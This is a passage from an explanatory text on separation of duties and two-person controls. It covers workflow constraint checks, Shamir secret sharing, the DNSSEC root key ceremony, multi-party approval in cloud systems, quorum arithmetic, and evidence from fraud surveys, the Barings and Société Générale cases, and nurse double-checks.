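A different user must perform each step, so the software compares the next person with the names already recorded in the payment's history. Once Hana releases the payment, nobody can act on it again, and the software no longer needs that history for access decisions.

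Brewer and Nash's Chinese Wall model attaches the history to the person instead. It is meant for people such as consultants, who could misuse one client's secrets to help a competitor. The model groups companies into conflict-of-interest classes, such as banks or oil companies. A new consultant may open any client's files. Once she has read Bank A's files, she may read more of them or an oil company's, but not Bank B's. The lecture notes *The Chinese Wall Policy* state the general rule that a person may read an object if it belongs to a company whose files she has already opened, or to a conflict class in which she has read nothing.

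A second rule limits writing. Suppose one consultant works for Bank A and an oil company, and a colleague works for Bank B and the same oil company. If the first consultant copied Bank A's plans into the oil company's file, the colleague could read them, even though neither consultant had opened both banks' files. The model therefore forbids a consultant to write to one company's files while able to read another company's information, unless that information has been disguised to hide the company's identity.

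Keeping and searching a complete history can take a lot of storage and computing time. *Specifying and Enforcing Constraints in Role-Based Access Control* (Crampton, 2003) argues, without giving measurements, that it would not scale to large applications, and proposes keeping a list of blocked actions for each user instead. When Farah raises payment 101, the software adds "approve 101" to her list, and it deletes the entry after George approves the payment. This works for pairs of actions. If the rule is that nobody may perform all three actions in a set, the first action does not determine which of the other two to block, and blocking both would be too strict. For payments, storage and computing time are rarely a concern, because a payment record can include the name of whoever raised it.

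History-based checks can also cover people who are likely to collude. In *Separation of duties for access control enforcement in workflow environments*, Botha and Eloff built a prototype that lets an administrator mark two people, such as brothers, as conflicting users. When Tom completes a purchase order, the approval task appears on Harry's work list but not on Tom's or his brother Dick's. The software checks again when Harry selects the task, in case his permissions have changed.

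### When nobody can finish the task

Each restriction leaves fewer people who can do the next step. Under a strict object-based rule, a task with four steps needs four people, so an office of three can never finish it. Looser rules can also make a task impossible to finish, but it is harder to predict when.

Suppose the firm adds a fourth step, reconciling the payment with the bank statement, and requires only that nobody perform two consecutive steps.

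| Step | Who may perform it |
| --- | --- |
| Raise | Farah, George |
| Approve | Farah, George |
| Release | George, Hana |
| Reconcile | Hana |

Farah raises a payment. She cannot approve it herself, so George does. He cannot then release it, so Hana does. Only Hana has permission to reconcile the payment, but she is now barred because she released it. The money has been paid out, and nobody is allowed to check it. Every step followed the rules, but Farah should not have been allowed to start a payment that nobody would be able to reconcile.

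Only one arrangement works, and we can find it by working backwards. Hana must reconcile, so George must release, Farah must approve and George must raise. If George is away, or if the firm starts barring whoever raises a payment from also releasing it, no arrangement works.

Researchers call this the workflow satisfiability problem. *The Authorization Policy Existence Problem* defines it using a set of steps *S*, a set of users *U*, a relation *A* specifying which users may perform which steps, and a set of constraints. A plan *π* assigns a user *π*(*s*) to each step *s*. The plan is valid if *A* allows each step's assigned user to perform it and the plan satisfies every constraint. A separation constraint on steps *s* and *s′* requires *π*(*s*) ≠ *π*(*s′*). The problem is to decide whether a valid plan exists.

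Trying every plan works only for small cases. Three people and four steps give 3⁴ = 81 plans. The paper mentions a loan process with 13 steps, which would give 10²⁶ plans for 100 people. Trying them all at a million plans a second would take about three trillion years.

The problem is computationally hard in general, but often manageable in practice because most processes have few steps. Wang and Li proved that when each constraint only requires two steps to be done by the same person or by different people, the problem is "fixed-parameter tractable", meaning that the running time may rise steeply with the number of steps but only moderately with the number of users.

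If a process has *k* steps and only separation constraints, any step with at least *k* authorised people can be assigned last, because the other steps occupy at most *k* − 1 people and somebody will always be free. Each remaining step has at most *k* − 1 candidates, so there are at most (*k* − 1)ᵏ plans to try, however many people the firm employs.

A later paper extended Wang and Li's result to "user-independent" constraints, which depend on whether the same person performs different steps but not on who that person is. According to the paper, these include almost all constraints that matter in access control. The rule about Tom and Dick is an exception because it names particular people. For arbitrary constraints, no comparably efficient method exists unless a widely accepted hypothesis in complexity theory is false.

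Farah's payment shows that finding one valid plan in advance is not enough. The software should repeat the check before each step, treating the assignments for completed steps as fixed. It would then stop Farah from raising the payment and leave that step to George.

A firm can also prevent dead ends by authorising enough people for each step. If a step has more authorised people than conflicting earlier steps, someone can always perform it, provided everyone is at work. Reconciling conflicts with one earlier step, releasing, so it needs two authorised people, but only Hana is authorised. Training a second person to reconcile would remove the dead end.

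### Choosing between static and dynamic checks

A dynamic check is suitable when the danger comes from one person performing two steps on the same item, such as raising and approving a payment. It requires a system that records both steps under the right person's name, and enough staff to finish the work. If a firm raises payments in its accounting system and approves them on the bank's website, the website needs a record of who raised each one. If that record isn't available, the firm should use a static rule.

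Static separation is better when the harm comes from actions on different items. An employee who diverts a payment by first changing the supplier's bank account has acted on the payment only once, so an object-based check does not catch the fraud. The firm could write a history rule that stops her from paying any supplier whose record she has changed. But that rule would have to link two kinds of record and specify how long a change counts, so it is simpler not to give her both permissions.

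Botha and Eloff also recommend static rules for policies that apply across the organisation and rarely change, such as the independence of auditors. An auditor has no everyday need to approve orders, so the firm loses little by forbidding it. Permission to edit the history also calls for a static rule, because Farah could use it to put George's name on 101 and then approve 101. A static rule still has to cover unfinished work when people change jobs, as Bob's order showed.

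A firm can use both methods in one process, with a static rule to keep auditors out of payments and a dynamic one to stop managers from approving payments they raised. Its scan will still report Farah and George because they hold both permissions. Before accepting those two conflicts, the firm should use a test account to raise a payment and try to approve it, then log out, log in again and retry the approval.

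## Designing a two-person rule

A check that stops Farah from approving her own payment guarantees only that somebody else takes part. How much that person can prevent depends on when he takes part, what he can see, and what Farah can do after he approves the payment.

### Four designs

The design that takes the least effort is to have one person approve an action before another carries it out. For example, George approves Farah's request, and she carries it out alone, perhaps hours later and in another city. Farah can't get access without a colleague's agreement, but once she has it, she may use it for something George didn't approve.

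Where that risk is too great, two people can stay present throughout. US rules for nuclear weapons require at least two authorised people whenever anyone has access to a weapon, and each must be able to recognise a wrong or unauthorised step. Missile launch crews use a related mechanism, in which two officers turn their keys at the same time in switches too far apart for one person to reach both. Keeping two people present doubles the labour, and a watcher who doesn't understand the work will prevent few wrong or unauthorised steps.

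A split secret works even when nobody is watching. Some banks have split a vault's combination between a manager and a colleague so that neither can open the vault alone. Once the vault is open, the split gives no further protection.

If one of those two managers falls ill, the vault stays shut. Quorum approval avoids this by requiring approval from any M of N named people, such as two of three. This rule sets how many people must take part, so a designer can combine it with any of the other designs.

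| Design | What it stops | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval before one person acts | Acts that no colleague has agreed to | Doing more than the colleague approved |
| Two people present throughout | Departures from the plan while the work is going on | Steps that the watcher cannot follow |
| Split secret | Use of the secret by anyone with too few shares | Anything done after the shares come together |
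| Quorum approval (M of N) | Acts with fewer than M approvals, without halting work when one person is away | Careless approval by M people |

NIST's control AC-3(2), dual authorization, requires two authorised people to approve any command or other action the organisation lists. It doesn't require both to be present, so an organisation can satisfy it with the cheapest design. NIST suggests rotating the duty to reduce the risk of collusion, and advises caution about requiring dual authorization where public or environmental safety depends on an immediate response.

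### Splitting a secret

Giving each of two people half the digits is a poor way to split a combination. A six-digit combination has a million possibilities, but a manager who knows three of the digits has only a thousand left to try.

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a better method in his 1979 paper *How to Share a Secret*. The secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each person receives one point on the line. Two points determine the line, while infinitely many lines pass through a single point.

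Suppose the secret is 7, and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The arithmetic keeps only remainders after division by 11, so 13 becomes 2. Whoever sets up the scheme picks a random slope from 0 to 10, say 3, which gives the line

*f(x)* = 7 + 3*x* (mod 11)

The three shares are *f*(1) = 10, *f*(2) = 13 → 2, and *f*(3) = 16 → 5.

If the first two people combine their shares, they can find the slope of the line. It goes from 10 to 2 in one step, a change of −8, which is 3 modulo 11, so the slope is 3. Going back one step from the first share gives the secret, 10 − 3 = 7.

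With only one share, the first person knows only that the line passes through 10. The secret could be 0 with a slope of 10, or 1 with a slope of 9, and so on. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the slope was chosen at random, so a single share gives no information about the secret. Real systems use the same arithmetic with very large numbers. To require M people instead of two, the scheme replaces the line with a curve of degree M − 1, which takes M points to determine.

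The method is weak when the shares are created and when they are combined, because whoever does either learns the secret. If one person reads her share aloud to the other, the other can compute the secret, remember it, and use it later without her.

A hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that stores and uses a cryptographic key internally, deals with much of this. People receive a signature or a decrypted message but never the key. The module can generate the key, export shares of it on smartcards, and rebuild it internally when enough cards are inserted. It can also keep the key intact and refuse to use it until M of N cardholders have authenticated. In either case, the module can't tell whether the cards are held by different people, so somebody who has collected three cards can pass for three people. The rules for keeping the cards therefore matter as much as the device.

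### The root key of the internet's naming system

The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. DNSSEC, a security extension to DNS, adds digital signatures so that software can detect an altered answer. The signatures form a chain that starts at the root zone, the directory of top-level domains such as .org. Verisign maintains the root zone and signs it with a key, which is itself signed with a second key, the key signing key (KSK). Anyone who could use the KSK freely could sign a false key, and software that trusts the root would accept it.

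Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) looks after the KSK. It is an affiliate of ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names, and performs the work known as the IANA functions. PTI uses the key at scheduled meetings called ceremonies, about four times a year. PTI's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) divides the means of reaching the key among these roles:

| Role | What the person holds | Number required |
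| --- | --- | --- |
| Ceremony Administrator | The guard key, one of two keys needed for every safe deposit box | 2 per facility |
| Internal Witness | Joint access to the rooms with the administrator; attests that the ceremony followed the procedure | 2 per facility |
| Safe Security Controller 1 | The combination of the safe that contains the HSM | 2 per facility |
| Safe Security Controller 2 | The combination of the safe that contains the deposit boxes | 2 per facility |
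| Crypto Officer | The other key to one deposit box, which contains a credential for the HSM | 7 per facility |
| Recovery Key Share Holder | One share of the master key that encrypts the backups | 7 in total |
| System Administrator | The codes that program the door locks and alarms | 2 per facility |

Crypto Officers and Recovery Key Share Holders come from the wider internet community and have no affiliation with PTI, ICANN or Verisign. PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) allows each person only one trusted role. It also bars anyone who helps control the KSK from helping control Verisign's key, and bars auditors from helping control either key. Under the 2022 procedure, a Crypto Officer or Safe Security Controller may serve only one facility, but an administrator or witness may serve several. With two facilities and no shared roles, the minimum staffing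 for one key is 35 people.

Reaching and activating the module takes at least seven people in four roles: an administrator, a witness, a controller for each safe, and three of the seven Crypto Officers. The procedure lists nine people for a key-signing ceremony, adding a second witness and a System Administrator to deal with technical failures.

A ceremony runs roughly as follows.

1. Beforehand, PTI's security staff write a script. They also compare a digital fingerprint of Verisign's request with Verisign over a separate channel, such as a telephone call.
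2. The administrator and a witness enter the ceremony room together, then the safe room, a cage that people can reach only from there. The other participants enter under escort.
3. The controllers open their safes. Each Crypto Officer opens a deposit box together with the administrator and takes out a credential in a tamper-evident bag.
4. Back in the ceremony room, three officers' credentials activate the module, one at a time.
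5. The participants check that the request is genuine, either through cryptographic proof linked to the previous request or by having a Verisign representative they know read out the fingerprint. The module then signs it.
6. They deactivate the module, reseal the equipment and credentials in signed bags, and return everything to the safes before anyone leaves.

The ceremony uses all four designs. A manager must authorise entry in advance, and PTI's *Root Zone KSK Operator Physical Security Policy* (2025) treats any other entry as an intrusion. The rule on who may enter the two inner rooms also covers who may remain, so the administrator cannot stay and work alone if the witness leaves. Activating the module requires a quorum of three officers, and the master key for the backups is split into seven shares, five of which are needed to recover it.

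PTI's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) also requires enough Crypto Officers to stay for as long as the module is active. Otherwise, three officers could unlock the module and leave, and the staff could then sign anything. When shares travel between facilities, the policy requires several couriers to divide the packages so that none of them can rebuild the master key. If anyone loses track of a package containing a new key, PTI must treat that key as compromised and never put it into service.

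The same document, which PTI publishes, sets the PIN on every smartcard to 11223344. A publicly known PIN adds no protection, so the quorum depends entirely on deposit boxes, rather than cryptography, to keep the cards away from each other and from the staff. This choice is defensible because a forgotten PIN could delay a ceremony.

Outsiders can check much of the procedure afterwards by comparing what the participants planned with what they did. For the ceremony of 11 February 2026 in El Segundo, California, IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 60* (2026) provides the proposed script, the annotated script, footage from three audit cameras, and logs from the module and the signing computer.

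### A command that waits for a colleague

Few organisations could run a ceremony every time an engineer restarts a server, so software companies usually hold a command until a colleague, often in another building, approves it. *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), a book by Google engineers, describes this practice, which Google calls multi-party authorization.

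In one of Google's arrangements, an engineer sends a risky command to an intermediary program, or proxy. The proxy checks a written policy, records the request, and, if the policy requires it, waits for approval from a member of a named group. Then the proxy runs the command. The engineer doesn't need permission to run the command directly, and shouldn't have it, because it would let them bypass the proxy.

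Adkins and colleagues point out that the person who requests an action and the person who approves it often use the same kind of centrally managed computer. An attacker who can break into one may be able to break into the other, then both make the request and approve it. Requiring approval from a separate device of a different type makes this harder.

Amazon and Microsoft sell similar cloud controls, but Amazon's applies approval to an operation and Microsoft's to a role. According to Amazon's documentation, AWS multi-party approval requires a minimum number of team members to approve a protected operation, such as gaining access to an isolated store of backups. According to Microsoft's documentation for Privileged Identity Management, part of its Entra identity service, an administrator asks to activate a role for which she is eligible. Once an approver agrees, she holds the role for a period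 that the organisation can set at up to 24 hours.

### One command or a whole session

Approving a role for a period is convenient, but it lets the executor act on the asset alone until the period ends. Suppose Ivan asks for eight hours as storage administrator to repair a failed backup. Julia approves the request for that repair, but the system grants him everything a storage administrator can do. The repair takes five minutes. For the remaining seven hours and 55 minutes, he can read every file the role covers without further approval. At 100 megabytes a second, he could copy nearly three terabytes in that time.

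The approval is still useful because a colleague knows that Ivan has the access, and because his account lacks the role the rest of the time, which helps if somebody steals his password. But Ivan can act alone between approval and expiry, so calling this a two-person rule would mislead an auditor.

Approving a single command closes most of that gap. Julia agrees to "restore backup 14 to server B", and the system permits only that. But if the command runs a script, Ivan could edit the script after Julia has read it, so the approval should include a fingerprint of the file and become invalid if the file changes. A command that opens an interactive session also leaves a gap, because Julia's approval then covers whatever Ivan types next.

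Some work, such as diagnosing an unfamiliar fault, does need a session because nobody can list the commands in advance. For this work, the organisation can follow the ceremony room's example and have Julia watch Ivan's screen, with the power to end the session. It can also give the session a narrower role that can read error logs but not customers' files.

### Who approves, and what they see

An approver needs enough skill to recognise a bad request. Under NIST's separate control on two-person approval of system changes, reproduced in *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change*, both people should be able to judge whether a change correctly implements what the organisation approved. That rules out having an unqualified assistant approve an expert's changes. The approver should also be free to refuse. Adkins and colleagues warn that an engineer may hesitate to reject a request from a manager or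 someone standing at his desk, and suggest letting approvers refer doubtful cases to a security team, even afterwards.

PTI's *Root Zone KSK Operator Personnel Security Policy* (2025) treats choosing people as part of the control, on the grounds that careless vetting undermines any rule that requires several people. PTI repeats background checks on everyone in a trusted role at least every five years.

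If the requester picks the approver, he will pick whoever answers fastest, and a dishonest requester will pick a friend. Sending the request to a whole group is only slightly better, because the least careful member may approve nearly every request. The system could instead choose at random among the qualified people on duty, much as the managers who used the RGL250 changed its active officers each morning. PTI spreads the work of each trusted role evenly among its holders, and its Crypto Officers serve limited terms.

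The approver's screen should show the exact command, the object it affects, and its main consequences, such as the number of files and where they will go. The system should take those details from the command itself. If Julia sees only Ivan's description, "routine backup repair", she is approving his account of the command. A long script can be just as unhelpful, because she may approve it without noticing the one line that matters. PTI's participants compare a short fingerprint, which anyone in the room can follow. A match confirms that they have Verisign's request, but not that the request is sensible.

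An approval should work once and expire soon if unused. Suppose that on Friday Julia approves Ivan's request to delete an old database because no program uses it. By Monday a colleague may have connected a new program to it. If the approval is still valid, Ivan can delete the database even though Julia would no longer agree. For most commands an hour is probably enough, and asking again takes little time.

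### Changing the rule itself

An administrator who can edit a two-person rule can bypass it, as with the approval step on a purchase order. For example, she could lower the threshold from two to one, approve her own request, and then restore the threshold. Changing or disabling the rule should therefore require at least as many people as the acts it governs. According to Amazon's documentation, an existing approval team must approve changes to its own membership and threshold.

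A team that must approve its own new members can become deadlocked. If an appointment needs three approvals and only two members remain, they cannot appoint a third. The organisation should replace members who leave while the team still has a quorum, and decide in advance who may rebuild the team if it loses its quorum.

PTI's *Root Zone KSK Operator Physical Access Control Procedure* (2025) divides the power to change the door locks. Only the System Administrator may program them, but the equipment is in the safe room, which he can enter only with the Ceremony Administrator and a witness. Those escorts must not have the programming codes. After each change, he prints a list of users for the Physical Access Control Manager, who compares it with the official list of who should have access, which the manager keeps. The manager repeats the comparison every year and after every ceremony. The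 System Administrator still produces the printout used to check his own work, so the escorts should watch him print it.

### How large a quorum

Raising M means that a thief needs more partners, but it also makes it more likely that too few people will be available for honest work. Raising N does the reverse. If each of N people is available with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of reaching a quorum is

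P(at least M available) = Σ C(N, *i*) *pⁱ* (1 − *p*)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = M to N

where C(N, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* people from N. For two of three people who are each available 90% of the time, this gives 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ = 0.972.

| Quorum | Absences that stop the work | Available if *p* = 90% | Available if *p* = 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 of 2 | 1 | 81% | 25% |
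| 2 of 3 | 2 | 97.2% | 50% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 99.1% | 50% |
| 3 of 7 | 5 | 99.98% | 77.3% |
| 5 of 7 | 3 | 97.4% | 22.7% |

Adding a third person to a pair cuts the failures from 19% to under 3%, which is probably the best bargain in the table. It has a price, because a dishonest requester now has two colleagues to approach instead of one. (The next section works out how the chance of collusion changes with the size of a quorum.)

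PTI's choices fit the pattern. It needs Crypto Officers for every ceremony, and they are outsiders with no contractual duty to attend, so it requires only three of the seven and can proceed with four absent. It requires five of the seven recovery shares because they are needed only after a serious failure, when people can wait, and because a stolen backup would do great harm if few shares were enough to open it.

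The calculation assumes that people are absent for unrelated reasons. A cancelled flight or a flu outbreak can keep several away at once, and then extra members of the same team help less than the table indicates. According to ICANN, for a time during the COVID-19 pandemic people could attend the key-signing ceremonies only remotely.

### When no second person is available

Suppose a hospital's records system fails at three in the morning, Ivan knows how to repair it, and no approver answers. A rule with no exception would keep doctors from their patients' records. NIST allows for such emergencies in control AC-3(10), audited override, which lets named roles bypass an access control under conditions the organisation has defined in advance. Engineers call this "breaking the glass", after the cover on a fire alarm.

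The override should be easy to use, but using it should always alert other people. PTI's facilities have ordinary keys for all doors in case the electronic locks fail or somebody is in danger, and using one always sets off an alarm. One key stays with the company that runs the building, and PTI keeps the other in a sealed bag in secure storage nearby. In software, the same design would alert several people at once, record everything Ivan does in a log he cannot edit, and require somebody else to review the log the next day.

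The access should also expire. NIST calls for emergency accounts to close automatically after a set period, because an administrator may otherwise close them only when convenient. It distinguishes these from accounts of last resort, which stay open permanently for use in events such as a network failure.

An override makes sense when delay is more dangerous than a mistake and a colleague can undo the mistake later, as with restarting the hospital's system. Sending a secret file out of the building usually doesn't meet both conditions.

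Arranging the work so that emergencies are rare is better still. PTI signs enough material at each ceremony to cover about 90 days, and schedules the ceremony at least 33 days before that period begins. If two officers miss their flights, PTI can choose another date. When too little time remains to reschedule, officers courier their deposit-box keys in tamper-evident packaging, if circumstances allow, under PTI's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025). As a last resort, staff drill the boxes open and film themselves doing it.

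The Crypto Officers' veto is not absolute, because their boxes can be drilled as a last resort. Since the PIN is public, the people who control the rooms and the two safes could then activate the module by colluding, with no outsider present. The officers would later find the broken locks, and the insiders would have to explain the entry records. An outsider's key is therefore good evidence that nobody has used the module secretly, but it cannot physically prevent determined insiders from using it.

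In April 2020 PTI added another option to the procedure for when it expects people or facilities to be unavailable for a long time. With approval from its own management and Verisign's, it can hold one ceremony early and sign for several future periods. PTI then stores the extra signatures securely and releases each one when it is due. Stealing these signatures would give a thief far less power than stealing the key, because each signature covers one particular set of keys and is valid for at most 21 days.

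## Evidence on whether a second person prevents harm

A two-person rule works if a dishonest employee has trouble finding a partner and an honest colleague notices when something is wrong. If few employees are dishonest, a dishonest one is unlikely to be paired with another. The evidence on whether honest colleagues notice problems comes from fraud cases, company accounts, hospital wards and one intelligence agency.

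### The odds of finding a partner

Suppose 1 employee in 200 would abuse sensitive access if given the chance. (Nobody knows the true proportion.) If a firm picks two employees independently, the chance that both are willing is

1/200 × 1/200 = 1/40,000

That figure makes a two-person rule look very strong, but it describes a random pair. It doesn't describe Ivan, who has already decided to steal and needs only one more person. If the system assigns him an approver at random, the chance that she is willing is 1 in 200. If he can choose among 50 approvers, each is unwilling with probability 0.995, so the chance that at least one is willing is

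1 − 0.995⁵⁰ = 1 − 0.778 = 0.222

or about 22%. Free choice makes Ivan's chance of finding a partner 44 times as high, which is a strong argument for having the system pick the approver.

The 22% assumes that Ivan can approach all 50 colleagues without anyone reporting him. Suppose instead that each honest colleague reports him with probability *r*, which ends the attempt. With *p* = 0.005 as the chance that a colleague is willing, an approach leads to neither a partner nor a report with probability *q* = (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*). His chance of finding a partner among *n* colleagues before anyone reports him is then

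*p*(1 − *qⁿ*)/(1 − *q*)

| Chance that an honest colleague reports him | He finds a partner first | Someone reports him first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 22.2% | 0% |
| 1% | 17.7% | 35.2% |
| 10% | 4.8% | 94.8% |
| 50% | 1.0% | 99.0% |

Even a modest chance of being reported makes recruiting an accomplice dangerous. A real thief would have better odds than the table shows, because he would start with a friend or a colleague in debt and might test the idea as a joke before proposing it.

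The same method shows how collusion depends on quorum size when the thief is one of the N members and nobody reports him.

| Quorum | Willing colleagues he needs | Chance that there are enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 1 in 200 |
| 2 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 of 5 | 2 of 4 | 1 in 6,700 |
| 3 of 7 | 2 of 6 | 1 in 2,700 |
| 5 of 7 | 4 of 6 | 1 in 108 million |

The last figure is not credible because it assumes that each member's honesty is independent of the others'. Seven people in one department may share a grievance or a manager who can end their careers, and one such manager is far more likely than four people who each decide independently to steal.

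Ivan may not need a willing partner. If 1 approver in 10 clicks "approve" without reading, a randomly assigned approver lets him through 10% of the time. If he can choose from 50 approvers, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one is careless. On these assumptions, carelessness is a much bigger weakness than collusion.

### What fraud investigators report

*Occupational Fraud 2026* is a survey of fraud by people against the organisations they work for, published by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators. Each investigator described the largest such case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. ACFE could use 2,402 of the 10,276 responses.

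| People involved | Share of cases | Lower-quartile loss | Median loss | Upper-quartile loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 51% | $12,000 | $55,000 | $250,000 |
| Two | 18% | $35,000 | $125,000 | $580,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $65,000 | $324,000 | $1,600,000 |

Collusion is common among the frauds that investigators see, making up a third of cases in the United States and Canada and well over half in Southern Asia and Sub-Saharan Africa. When investigators said who else took part, 48% of the answers were other employees, 29% were suppliers and 11% were customers. A conflict matrix covers only employees, since a supplier who pads an invoice holds no permissions in the firm's systems.

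ACFE suggests that groups cause larger losses partly because they can get around controls together. That is plausible, but a large theft may also need more people. Rank may also explain part of the difference. Executives can more easily enlist subordinates, and the median loss was $475,000 when the main culprit was an owner or executive, compared with $50,000 when it was an ordinary employee.

Investigators also named the main weakness behind each fraud, most often a lack of internal controls (33%), followed by the override of existing controls (19%) and a lack of management review (18%). ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024) gave almost the same figures for the first two, 32% and 19%. "Internal controls" covers much more than segregation of duties, so these figures don't show how many of the frauds a second person could have stopped.

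A sample of detected frauds cannot show how well segregation works, because it leaves out the frauds that segregation prevented. Suppose employees would attempt 200 frauds alone and 20 with a partner. Without segregation, all 220 succeed, and 9% involve collusion. If segregation stops nine-tenths of the solo attempts and none of the joint ones, 20 of each remain, and the share involving collusion rises to 50%. The share would also be 50% if segregation stopped nothing and half of all attempts involved a partner, so ACFE's figure, which is close to 50%, is consistent with either case. The survey also omits undiscovered frauds, and it overrepresents large losses because investigators report their largest case.

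The detection figures are more encouraging. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as the next most common method, and more than half of the tips came from employees. This shows that someone who tries to recruit a colleague runs a real risk of being reported, although the figures don't measure how often employees report such attempts.

### Barings: one man on both sides

Barings, a London merchant bank, collapsed in February 1995 because of losses at its Singapore subsidiary, where Nick Leeson was both general manager and head trader. He was authorised to exploit small differences in the price of futures (contracts to buy or sell at a set price on a later date) between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges. This carried little risk because it involved buying on one exchange while selling on the other. Leeson also made unauthorised outright bets on Japanese share and bond prices,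 which lost money.

Nick Leeson could hide his trading losses at Barings because he also controlled the back office, which processes and settles trades. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), a summary of the official British inquiry, describes how he manipulated the records of his trades and kept the losses in secret accounts. The hidden loss passed £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million by the end of 1994. It reached £827 million by the time the bank failed, and closing the remaining positions brought it to £927 million.

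Kenneth Clarke, the finance minister, told Parliament that Barings' internal auditors had recommended in 1994 that Leeson give up the back office, and that the bank had not acted on this (Hansard, 1995). The auditors carried out their review that August. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia, Barings might have survived if it had discovered the loss at the end of 1994, when it had about £350 million of capital. If the bank had appointed an independent head of settlements that autumn, that person would have had a few months to find the secret accounts.

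But the lack of separated duties in Singapore was only part of the problem, because people in London had evidence and didn't use it. They sent Leeson money without comparing his requests with any known trades. On paper, Barings was lending clients more than £300 million against collateral of about £31 million, and nobody questioned it. Singapore's investigators found that Baring Securities, a company in the same group, received details every day of margin calls, the exchange's demands for cash to cover possible losses, according to the Risk.net article *Baring Securities had full details of Leeson trades, says Singapore report*. A back-office manager who reported to Leeson and trusted him might have done no better than the people in London.

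The British inquiry could not establish whether Leeson acted alone, because legal obstacles prevented it from seeing some of the Singapore documents. But it listed clear segregation of duties among its five main lessons for managers.

### Société Générale: separate on paper

The French bank Société Générale, unlike Barings, separated trading from settlement. One of its traders, Jérôme Kerviel, still built up a hidden €49 billion bet on European share indices in January 2008. The bank lost €6.4 billion closing it, or €4.9 billion after subtracting the hidden profits he had made in 2007.

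Kerviel was supposed to keep his positions roughly balanced, so that a gain on one would offset a loss on another. According to *Mission Green* (2008), Société Générale's internal investigation, he hid a one-sided bet by buying real futures and then entering an invented trade in the opposite direction, so the system showed little net risk. He chose kinds of trade that the bank would not confirm with the other party for some time, cancelled each one before anyone checked it, and entered another. The inspectors counted 947 such trades.

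To hide his profits, he entered pairs of invented trades at false prices. In one pair he recorded buying 2,266,500 shares at €63 and selling them at €53, which created a fictitious loss of €22.7 million.

A trading assistant in the middle office, which records traders' deals and makes the first checks on them, should have been an obstacle. He reported to the operations division, not to the trading desk. But the French banking regulator, the Commission bancaire, found that the assistants were not independent of the traders in practice. It also noted in its decision (*Bulletin officiel du CECEI et de la Commission bancaire*, 2008) that traders on Kerviel's desk had very broad rights to create, change and delete trades in the computer system. The permissions therefore did not enforce the separation of duties shown on the organisation chart. A scan of the kind described earlier could have found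 that conflict.

The assistant entered almost 15% of the invented trades. The inspectors suspected collusion, partly because he had sent Kerviel an email whose subject line gave a figure close to the true hidden profit. They could not question him because of the criminal investigation, and left the matter to the courts. Transparency International BiH's *Trader faces trial over alleged $7B fraud* (2009) quotes the bank's lawyer as saying that judges cleared him in 2009.

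An assistant can defeat a control without being an accomplice. In July 2007, a colleague asked Kerviel's assistant to explain a discrepancy between the trading records and the accounts. The assistant asked Kerviel and passed on his answer unchanged, so the explanation seemed to come from someone independent of the trader.

Other control staff noticed many anomalies. The inspectors found 39 alerts directly linked to the fraud, including one about a trade due to mature on a Saturday. Staff nearly always followed their procedures, but the procedures didn't tell them to verify what Kerviel said, and few did so unprompted. He lied, forged emails on seven occasions, and often cancelled or changed a suspicious trade, which made the anomaly disappear. According to the Commission bancaire, the control units gave priority to clearing anomalies and had no way to spot that many came from one trader.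 Kerviel had also once worked in the middle office and knew its checks. The bank stressed this in its account to the authorities, and France's finance minister repeated it in *Rapport au Premier ministre* (2008).

*Mission Green* is the bank's own version of events, and Kerviel has maintained that his superiors knew what he was doing. The inspectors found no sign that his superiors knew of his methods or the size of his positions. The regulator largely agreed with the inspectors about the weakness of the controls and fined the bank €4 million.

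These two disasters show that a separate reporting line is not enough. The second person also needs evidence that the first person cannot alter, and a reason to doubt what the first person says. The disasters do not show how often segregation succeeds, because a fraud that a settlements clerk stops in its first week does not lead to a public inquiry.

### Weak controls and company accounts

Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, companies listed in the United States have had to disclose material weaknesses, which are control gaps serious enough to let a major misstatement into the accounts. Ge and McVay (2005), in *The Disclosure of Material Weaknesses in Internal Control after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, examined 261 companies that had disclosed one and found that poor segregation of duties was a common problem. These companies tended to be smaller, less profitable and more complex than others,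 so it is hard to tell whether poor segregation itself leads to misstatements. Having too few accountants to divide the work probably also makes errors more likely.

Donelson, Ege and McInnis (2017), in *Internal Control Weaknesses and Financial Reporting Fraud*, found that companies reporting material weaknesses were more likely to have a fraud come to light later. The link came mainly from company-wide weaknesses rather than those in particular processes. They suggest that weak controls may give managers an opportunity to commit fraud, or may be a sign that managers care little about honest reporting. Separating duties would help limit the opportunity but do little about managers' indifference.

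Disclosure is also a poor measure of how good the controls are. Rice and Weber (2012) found that among companies that had corrected their accounts because of errors linked to weak controls, only a minority had disclosed the weakness at the time. The auditors of Leeson's Singapore subsidiary had also judged its controls satisfactory. None of these three studies separates the effect of segregation from that of other controls, so they don't provide an effect size for it.

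### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals provide the most direct tests of whether a second person helps, because many require two nurses to check certain medicines and researchers can count the errors. In theory, the benefit depends on how independently the nurses check. If each misses 10% of wrong doses and they check independently, both miss only 1%. But if the second nurse sees the first one's answer and 80% of the time accepts it without calculating, both miss 10% × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1) = 8.2%, which is little better than the 10% one nurse would miss alone.

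An Australian trial by Kruse and colleagues (1992) compared having one nurse give medicines on hospital wards with having two. Errors fell from 2.98 per thousand medicines given with one nurse to 2.12 with two, a reduction of 29%.

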